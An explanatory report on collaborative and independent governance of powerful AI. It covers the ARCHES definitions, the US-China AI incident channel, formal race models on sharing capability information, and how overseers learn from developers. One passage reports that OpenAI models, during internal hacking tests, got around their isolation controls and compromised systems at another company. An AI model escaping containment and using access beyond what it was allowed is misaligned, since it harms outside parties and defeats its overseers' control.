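# Collaborative and Independent Governance of Powerful AI

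## What collaborative and independent governance of AI mean

AI governance means deciding which AI systems people may build and use, and on what conditions, and checking that they meet those conditions. Governments do part of this through laws and public agencies, and companies do part through their own safety rules and tests. Governance is independent when each government or company relies on what it can find out and enforce by itself, and collaborative when they share information and make commitments to each other. Do governments and companies oversee AI better when they share more information and make more commitments to each other?

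A prominent test case came in September 2026, when the presidents of the United States and China agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Analysts interviewed by ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw the two countries as facing a shared risk while still competing with each other.

Developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator is a public agency with legal power over an industry. It can write binding rules, demand documents, impose fines and sometimes forbid a product. A public AI testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government body that examines models for dangerous abilities, like skill at breaking into computer networks, often before the developer releases them (pre-deployment testing). It usually cannot forbid anything, so its findings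 change little unless a developer or a regulator acts on them. An auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company does what it claims. Regulators, testing institutes, auditors and courts are all overseers.

Developers are often in a race, where each gains from being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. Suppose a developer could test a new model for three more months. If its rival will not wait, the developer loses customers and the world still gets a hastily tested model from the rival. Both companies may therefore release early even if each would prefer that both wait.

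### The definitions in ARCHES

Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, surveyed twenty-nine directions for technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Some of those directions concern AI systems that answer to several parties, so Critch and Krueger had to say what it means for the parties to oversee a system together.

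The paper defines collaboration in the oversight of AI as "the exchange of reliable information and commitments between the stakeholders", who may be governments, companies or other established groups. Collaborative governance is collaboration specifically in the legal governance of AI. The paper describes its opposite, independent governance, only in passing, as governance by "essentially separate institutions". This seems to mean institutions that do not rely on each other's information or promises.

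The word "legal" in the definition makes collaborative governance narrower than most people's idea of AI governance. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the term beside several definitions of "AI governance", most of which include norms, policies and institutions of every sort. On a strict reading, a private safety pact between two developers would not count as collaborative governance, even though the developers would be collaborating on oversight. Section 7.1 of ARCHES does not specify how strictly to read the word. The terminology review quotes only the second step of the definition and omits the exchange of information and commitments, which is the part that might be measurable.

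The ARCHES definition also includes the word "reliable", so a channel that carries rumours or reassurances adds very little collaboration, however often the parties use it. Two governments can open a telephone line quickly, but they also need useful information to share on it. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society argues that the two leaders' endorsement of the US-China talks will yield "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a response.

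Critch and Krueger then set the objective of facilitating collaborative governance. This means making it easier for diverse stakeholders to oversee powerful AI together, while avoiding forms of collaboration that would be unsafe, or needlessly burdensome compared with independent governance. Because the objective includes this comparison, a collaborative scheme has to do better than separate institutions would have done on their own.

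The objective is also partly technical, because an AI system's design can widen or narrow its overseers' choices. ARCHES mentions systems that take in the beliefs and values of several users, which would let rival parties share control of one system. If parties cannot share control, each has some reason to race for a say in how the technology is first used. Another example is an easy and safe shutdown procedure, which a governing committee could give every member the right to start.

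### Information and commitments

Information and commitments are different. Information covers facts such as what a model can do or what went wrong in a test. A commitment is a promise about future conduct, with or without a penalty for breaking it. Critch and Krueger write elsewhere in ARCHES that overseers might exchange information, commitments or both.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI offers governments a plan that is both highly collaborative and highly independent. Public institutions would evaluate models before release, developers would follow a common transparency framework, and the leading companies would jointly keep the pace of development in step with safety, with governments helping to monitor them. This is a proposal, and it comes from a company it would bind. Arms control has produced working examples of such arrangements. The 2010 New START treaty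 between the United States and Russia combined a ceiling on deployed nuclear warheads with regular data exchanges and on-site inspections.

The US-China incident channel is almost entirely for sharing information. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and that both governments had announced it by the end of that week. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe a bilateral communication channel in almost the same words, except that the American text uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

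The passages quoted from the two texts do not define an incident, but recent events suggest what governments might have to report through the channel. OpenAI has disclosed that during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems at another company, Hugging Face. A government that learned early of such an event in the other country could warn its own network operators, but it would have no say over what the other country's developers did next. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

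A promise to send warnings is a commitment, but a weak one, since it doesn't limit anyone's freedom to build or release anything. It is also vague. EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Companies have similar arrangements. In August 2026, an industry group around the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes it as a way to share intelligence on security threats.

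Two months after the summit, the same two presidents did nearly the reverse. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a commitment on a grave subject, but from the promise alone neither government learns how the other's military systems work, or whether a human who is "involved" has ten minutes or two seconds to decide.

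American limits on the sale of AI chips to China involve neither element, because the United States sets them by its own law and asks China for no promise or data. Bessent kept these export controls out of the incident channel he proposed, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The United States kept changing them separately, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts new US curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations after the November summit.

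The chip controls also show that the labels "collaborative" and "independent" describe a relationship between particular parties, and apply only loosely to a policy as a whole. The controls are independent governance between the United States and China, but they also require American chipmakers to tell their own government a good deal about what they want to sell and to whom.

ARCHES describes governance as more collaborative when it involves more exchange of information and commitments. A scheme with more of both than another is more collaborative, but the definition doesn't rank two schemes when each has more of one. For example, the incident channel involves more information but less commitment than the military pledge. Whether more collaboration makes AI safer therefore depends on what is exchanged and between whom. Exchanging more information might speed up a race between rival developers,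 even where more commitments between them would slow it down.

### Three reasons to collaborate and four pitfalls

Critch and Krueger imagine several institutions using the same powerful AI capability, for instance to distribute electricity, or to do health research across countries where patients' privacy is hard to negotiate. They see three reasons why those institutions might want to govern it together. Joint governance could secure fair representation for diverse views and aims, pool the institutions' knowledge and reasoning, and give shared concerns, such as survival, more weight relative to aims that only one institution cares about.

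Their argument about extinction rests on pooled knowledge and shared concerns. A committee drawn from several institutions is less likely to take a terrible risk by accident, because one member may notice what another missed. It is also less likely to take the risk on purpose, because it counts losses that a single company would ignore. Suppose releasing a system would bring one company a gain of 3, but the danger amounts to a loss of 2 for that company and 2 for a second company. The first company would release the system if it decided alone, since its gain of 3 exceeds its own loss of 2. If the two companies decided together and counted both losses, they would hold back, since the total loss of 4 exceeds the gain.

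The sum includes only the members' gains and losses. If the release would benefit each of the two companies by 3 and the danger would harm them by a total of 4, they compare 6 with 4 and go ahead, even if the danger would harm the public by 10. Giving more weight to the members' common interests helps safety when they share a wish to stay alive, but they may also share a wish to ship quickly or keep newcomers out.

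Critch and Krueger are open about this side of it, and warn that more collaboration carries no guarantee of more safety or effectiveness. They name four pitfalls:

- Fragility: institutions that come to depend on one another can fail together.
- Interference: their operations can become entangled in ways that cause errors nobody expected.
- Collusion: by working together they can gain too much power over other institutions or the public.
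- Groupthink: the members of a group can bend their own beliefs to fit its consensus.

They have a mixed view of how collaboration affects groupthink. Contact with outsiders may correct an institution's entrenched errors, but if the collaborating institutions start to see themselves as one large group, errors may become entrenched across the whole group.

Critch and Krueger left open the question of when, and in what ways, collaborative governance works better than independent governance, which they called daunting. Lacking a satisfying theory, they recommended learning from the record of other safety-critical technologies. They pointed to studies of failed team decisions in aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and to research on organisations such as air traffic control that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. This is sensible, but a low accident rate in one organisation does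 not by itself show whether collaboration between organisations produced it.

### The definition in public administration

Scholars of public administration used the phrase "collaborative governance" in a different sense for years before ARCHES. In 2008, Ansell and Gash's *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* reviewed 137 cases, many of them local disputes over natural resources and a disproportionate number of them American. It defines collaborative governance by six conditions: a public agency starts the forum; parties from outside the state take part; those parties share in making decisions rather than only being consulted; the forum is formally organised and meets as a group; it aims at consensus, even if it fails to reach one; and it deals with public policy or public management.

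The agency may make the final decision, but it may not collect opinions in a survey and then decide in private. Ansell and Gash offer workforce investment boards as an example. A 1998 US law required states and localities that took federal money for job training to convene public and private members to develop and oversee policy on training and unemployment.

The US-China incident channel falls outside this definition. Two governments set it up, no company or citizens' group participates, and its purpose is not to make decisions. Ansell and Gash exclude even coordination between agencies of a single government if nobody from outside the state takes part. The channel does count under ARCHES, at least on a loose reading of "legal governance" that includes governments warning each other about systems under their jurisdiction.

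An arrangement can also fit Ansell and Gash's definition of collaborative governance but involve hardly any collaboration by the ARCHES definition. For example, a regulator might convene developers, consumer groups and scientists to agree on rules for testing AI models. They meet every month, argue in good faith about principles and vote on a text, but the developers never disclose a test result and nobody promises to follow the text. This involves little collaboration in the ARCHES sense because the participants have exchanged almost no reliable information or commitments.

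Ansell and Gash treat joint decisions as central, but the definition in ARCHES omits them, even though the paper's safety argument is about a committee, which is a body for making joint decisions. It seems better to count joint decisions as a third element, alongside information and commitments, than to treat them as a kind of commitment. A party that promises to abide by whatever the group decides does not know what it is promising to do, unlike a party that pledges to delay a particular release.

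Ansell and Gash kept their definition of collaborative governance narrow so that they could compare similar cases. They still had to give up a planned statistical analysis because the case studies used no common language and left out too much data. Findings about when watershed councils succeed may offer some hints for AI, but they cannot show that two rival governments or developers would get similar results from an arrangement with no convening agency and no shared forum.

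### Two meanings of "independent"

In "independent governance", "independent" describes institutions that act separately from each other. Two countries' regulators govern independently if each writes its own rules and runs its own tests without waiting for the other's results or promises. When OpenAI asks governments to support "independent assessments" of AI models, "independent" means that the assessor is free from the influence of the company being assessed. This kind of independence, called auditor independence, depends partly on who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may examine, and whether the company can soften the findings before anyone else reads them.

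An auditor can be independent of the companies it audits even when it is part of a collaborative scheme. Suppose three developers promise each other that none will release a model until an outside auditor has examined it, and that all three will see the results. This is the opposite of independent governance, because the developers share information and make commitments to each other. The auditor can still be independent, for instance if a public body appoints it and pays it from a common fund. An auditor that each developer picks for itself and can drop the next year is in a weaker position. Wherever companies promise to bring in outside auditors, it is worth asking who chooses them and who can drop them. Six companies made such a promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters in December 2026.

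A regulator may also exchange nothing with its counterparts abroad and still depend on one large developer at home for data, technical advice and its officials' next jobs. It governs independently of other institutions but drifts towards what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

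## Whether rival developers are safer when they can see each other's progress

Developers in a race know only partly how far along their rivals are. If they told each other more, a developer might learn that nobody is close behind and take more time over safety, or learn that a rival is close and take less. Researchers have built several formal models of this situation and reached different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and what rivals can see, which may be how capable an AI system is or whether its developer is still building.

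### A race in which knowledge can add danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much later work builds. In it, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, representing its talent, money and ideas, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

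A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, but when it is small, a weak developer can easily make up the difference by skipping precautions.

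Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which developers know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For each case they work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

When capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its hastier AI works. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

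s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to try to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, giving it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.25 from losing. A leader with a lead of 0.4 can choose a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

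Averaged over all the leads that might occur, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two developers:

| What each developer knows | High enmity, talent matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, talent matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. A developer that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only raise the risk of disaster in a race it would have won anyway.

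In the high-enmity column, public knowledge is also less safe than private knowledge. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak developer wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong developer takes large risks if a rival is close behind, which happens more often than every developer being weak.

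In the other column, however, public knowledge is safer than private. This matters because complete ignorance is hardly an option any more. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that developers were close to it, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models all the time, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge. The paper gives no general answer about which is safer. It recommends encouraging sharing when μ and enmity are both low and secrecy when either is higher, but warns that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

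Enmity can also change. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the same model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If developers pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, losing is half as bad for them, so an enmity of 0.5 becomes 0.25. A lead of 0.1 then supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. They also found that developers often have a wider range of pledges worth joining once they know everyone's capabilities. So public knowledge might make a race more dangerous without an agreement, but also make an agreement easier to reach.

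### How much a small lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where a higher score only makes winning more likely. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

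exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than the other's wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Telling the two states about each other's capabilities can make them more careful or less, depending on how close they are. If they learn that they are far apart, the state behind sees little point in cutting corners on safety, and the state ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But both have a strong reason to cut corners if they learn that they are close.

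Whether public knowledge is safer on average depends on m. When m is low, skipping precautions adds very little to a developer's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. The calming effect on unequal rivals is then larger than the effect on close ones, and public knowledge is safer than private. When m is high, a small gain in speed can decide the race, so close rivals give up a great deal of safety, and with high enmity public knowledge can become more dangerous than private. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6. The race is still fairly uncertain at that value, as the 65% figure shows.

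The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both find that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, and that public knowledge can be safer or less safe than private knowledge. Even in a fully decisive race, openness need not add much risk. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

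Whether openness helps in AI therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early on, when researchers do not know what it takes to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States pressed ahead at great cost.

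A developer that releases an AI system one month before its rival may win some customers for about a month, which suggests a low m. But if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a one-month lead could grow to a year, and m would be high. Publishing capability levels could therefore improve safety for years and then reduce it near the end of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold m fixed and assume that both states know its value, so their model cannot represent this change.

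The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States publicly that a close rival was ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, gave the American programme new urgency, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret in the 1970s and 1980s without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the paper's model but are only weak evidence for it, because the paper does not test the model on a full set of races.

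### Seeing a rival stop

In both of these models, each competitor chooses its safety level once, whereas real developers keep building and could stop at any time. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why it is so hard for two companies to stop.

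In the model, each company's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends all profits for good. If a company stops developing its technology, it keeps earning from what it has already built but can never start again. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk.

Suppose another month of development carries a 5% chance of disaster and would permanently raise a company's profits by 4% if its rival stood still. If the rival has already stopped, the company should stop too, because the risk is larger than the gain. Now suppose companies A and B are both still building, and A stops. If B can see this, B stops for the same reason. A can expect this, so it can stop first without falling behind. If B cannot see that A has stopped, B keeps building, and A loses ground while still being exposed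 to the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will build past the point where the risk overtakes the gain. But the companies can still accept an enormous risk. If the chance of disaster in the example were 2% a month, both would keep going whatever they saw. They also never stop earlier than a single company with no rivals would. And they count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, ignoring the harm to everyone else.

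#### Delayed news

When news of a stop arrives late, company A has to wait for company B to notice that A has stopped. If the average delay is too long, the companies stop in some equilibria, but in another neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, both stop in every equilibrium, but each holds out for a while in the hope that the other will stop first. They overshoot less when the delay is shorter.

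In the paper's numerical example, the critical delay is 15 periods on average, even though a continued race would bring disaster after an average of one period. Slow information is good enough in this example because stopping together is worth so much more than continuing to race. But someone still has to get information about a developer's progress, and its public releases won't provide it. Outsiders see internal progress only after a lag, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its own model, so a developer that has stopped can look the same for months as one preparing its next release.

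#### Doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then assume each company suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever the danger. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, the companies race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, they may stop together at an agreed moment or never stop. At high trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

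The more dangerous the technology is, the less the companies need to trust each other. With an average delay of two periods, the formulas for the numerical example require each company to think its rival is at least 9% likely to be rational. If the danger is two-fifths lower, the requirement rises to about 38%. Companies facing nearly certain disaster will take a chance on a rival they barely trust because they have little to lose.

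Faster news can also do harm when trust is limited. If two companies have agreed to stop on the same day, faster news gives each a stronger incentive to keep building that day and stop only after seeing the other stop. Suppose each company in the example thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational. The joint stop then breaks down once the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, but the companies become willing to stop first only when it falls below about 0.6. At delays between those two values, they race to disaster. This drawback of transparency seems narrow, since according to the same formulas it arises in this example only when trust lies between roughly 7% and 12%.

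A bigger worry is that real pauses are reversible, since a developer that halts a training run can start another the next week. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on the race no longer holds if companies can resume. The threat to resume might prolong a race, or it might help companies agree to stop earlier. In either case, each company would need to be able to check that the other was still holding back, not just see it stop once.

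#### How people behaved in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

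The researchers had predicted in advance that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis that they had not planned in the same way, the clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People were also more likely to switch back to safety after the rival made a safe choice.

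This fits the idea that visible restraint encourages restraint. But visible recklessness also spread, and participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks instead of giving up. That counts somewhat against the claim that rivals take fewer risks when they learn that they are far apart, although the effect of race position was statistically fragile. The experiment cannot show whether visibility makes a race safer overall, because no group played without seeing the rival's previous choices.

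### What developers might tell each other

Developers can share several kinds of information about their work, and the risks differ:

- A capability level is a measurement of what a model can do, such as how often it finds a certain type of software flaw.
- A capability finding is a method that would help the reader build a stronger model.
- A safety finding concerns what is dangerous about a model, or how to control it.

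The race models above deal mostly with capability levels. Publishing a level changes what rivals believe about the gap between them, but not the gap itself.

Sharing a capability finding changes the gap between developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a similar kind of help, cheaper computing power for one competitor. When safety measures greatly reduce performance, helping the weaker competitor narrows the gap, and both then cut corners to win. When safety measures reduce performance only a little, this harm mostly disappears. The paper also describes a 2022 result by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader shares some of its technology and the laggard leaves the race in return. This can benefit both if they are not too close to begin with. Handing over capability findings without such a condition looks like the riskiest kind of sharing between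 close rivals.

Safety findings can accidentally reveal how capable a developer's models are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it set up a project to help defenders fix them. Everyone who read the warning also learned that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme of access for trusted cybersecurity users. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement influenced this expansion. Mathematics offers better evidence that news of progress can prompt a rival to act. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

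Ding models a developer that has proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, but it also lets a rival infer that the developer is probably advanced, since advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often. The rival speeds up if this news about progress outweighs the newly confirmed danger. Advanced developers lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often than others, and some of the most important warnings are never published.

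In this model, paying developers to publish warnings can also make their rivals speed up more often. Over a certain range, doubling a developer's total benefit from reporting doubles the number of warnings and also doubles the chance that a given warning makes the rival speed up. The rival therefore speeds up four times as often. Someone who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate, and might think the policy was a complete success.

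Developers can still have good reason to disclose dangers. Ding shows that if a developer's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also hurt the developer, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even after the rival responds, because it would stay silent if it expected that response to outweigh the benefit. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, because a developer may then publish for the money. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can make rivals much less likely to speed up after each public warning.

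### Sharing safety research between rival countries

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety research that countries such as the United States and China could do together without helping each other build dangerous systems. They considered four risks: joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

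They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. It mostly confirms what one side has already stated, so it need not teach anyone how to build a better model. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, which mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which would also help the US-China incident channel.

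Infrastructure and evaluations looked harder to share safely. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations test what a model can do, and good testers use special techniques to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became part of how some developers set up their models. So a technique developed for testing may also improve a model's performance in ordinary use. A rival can also use a test for a dangerous ability as a target when developing its own models.

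Verification has its own risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may learn how the owner protects it. A country could also hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them. Limiting what an instrument can record can also help. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

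Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Many AI safety techniques are harder to separate from a model's capabilities. For example, training models on human feedback was developed partly to make them follow people's wishes, but it also makes them more useful.

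A group of specialists ranked the four areas by reasoned judgement. They did not measure how much capability leaks through each kind of project or try to compare the benefits. Still, verification looks like a particularly good candidate, because it is also what Fudenberg and Koh's companies lack when they cannot see each other stop. A tool that confirmed only that a rival had paused a large training run would reveal little about how to build a better model.

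### Other assumptions, and the problem of truthful disclosure

Some of the models' simplifications probably make the race look safer than it is. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality the second and third developers may also be running dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter too, each state got less of the benefit of its own care, and the overall risk rose. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that something similar could weaken their result about stopping. If each active company adds to the danger, one company's exit reduces the danger for the rest, which might encourage them to continue for longer.

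The most questionable assumption in these models is that whatever rivals learn about each other is true. In *Racing to the Precipice* and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, capabilities are either public or not, and nobody decides whether to disclose them. In *Racing to Ruin*, news of a stop can be late but never false, and in Ding's model, developers can hide a danger but cannot invent one.

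Developers would often gain by lying. Return to the race with an enmity of 0.5 and a true lead of 0.1. Under honest disclosure the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the runner-up can expect a payoff of 0.1. Suppose that the runner-up instead understates its capability, and the leader believes that the lead is 0.4. The leader relaxes and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the lie has raised its payoff from 0.1 to almost 0.7. (Oddly, the chance of disaster in this one race falls from 80% to about 30%, because both developers are taking more care.)

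A leader that expects such lies will ignore what its rival announces. The two developers are then back to private knowledge, however much they publish, and lose any benefit public knowledge might have brought.

Lying to exaggerate progress can also be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its real capabilities.

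Some disclosures are easier to make credible than others. A developer can prove that its model has a certain ability by letting an outsider watch the model use it. Proving that it has no stronger model in reserve, or that it has stopped training, is much harder because the outsider would have to rule out every other computer the developer might be using. A rival deciding whether to stop needs this second kind of proof.

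## What overseers learn from developers, and what they miss

Regulators and testing institutes get most of their information about the strongest models from the companies that build them, and those companies usually decide what to share. A company can hardly prove to these overseers that they have seen everything important, which is much the same problem rival developers face.

### How information reaches an overseer

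Before anyone can report how good a new model is at, for example, breaking into computer networks, someone has to measure it. The developer normally does this and chooses the tests. If it tries the model only on small practice networks, an overseer who obtains every test result still won't know how well the model can break into real ones.

Someone at the company then decides whether to share the result. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading developers promised to share details they could not publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". A company can keep this promise while sharing very little. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that the promise needs to be much more specific.

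When overseers receive information matters as much as what it contains. Pistillo and Stix found that developers often shared information about a model's capabilities only on release, and that none of the voluntary codes they reviewed, such as the G7's, required them to share it earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, until August. An overseer who first reads about a dangerous ability on release day is too late to help prevent the release and can only help limit the damage.

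Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as internal tests reveal them, with tighter secrecy as a model approaches an agreed limit. For hacking, a developer might first report when a model can exploit simple, well-known flaws, long before it could take over a network by itself.

The overseer also needs enough detail to judge the result. A low score on a hacking test can mean that the model is weak at hacking, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its best performance. The overseer can't tell which from a one-page summary. The full record of the test might make this clear, but readers could also learn from it how to carry out an attack.

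The overseer may then want to pass the information on to other agencies or other countries. Each new recipient might be able to use it but might also leak it. A developer that expects its reports to be shared widely has a reason to put less in them.

Finally, the overseer has to be able to act on the information. A security agency, for example, can warn the people who run networks. A report is unlikely to help if it goes to a body that has no relevant power and no duty to pass it on.

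### When silence is informative

A developer can mislead an overseer without lying, by revealing only the results that make it look good. This selective disclosure works only if the overseer doesn't know what the developer is leaving out.

Suppose a developer's test of a model is equally likely to show low, medium or high risk, which the overseer scores as 1, 5 and 9. The developer can disclose the result or stay silent, but it can't fake it, and it wants the overseer to think the risk is as low as possible.

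If the overseer knows that the test took place, hiding a bad result is useless. A developer with a low result will show it. The overseer can then infer that a silent developer has a medium or high result, an average of 7, so a developer with a medium result will show it too. Only a developer with a high result gains nothing by disclosing it, so the overseer can treat silence as a 9. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists now call it unravelling.

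Now suppose the overseer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. A developer that ran no test is also silent, and can't prove that it has no result. Out of six developers, three have no result, and the other three have one low, one medium and one high result. The two with low and medium results disclose them, which leaves four silent developers. Three of these have untested models with an average risk of 5, and one has a model with a risk of 9, so the average is 6. The overseer therefore estimates the risk of the worst model at 6 instead of 9. If the overseer puts the chance of a test at one in ten, it estimates a silent developer's risk at about 5.1, barely above the 5 it would assume for any untested model.

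An overseer can therefore gain a lot from a list of the tests a developer has run, even before it sees any results. Thurnherr (2025) similarly argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies can more easily withhold information from a testing institute that cannot compel them to share it or doesn't know what to request.

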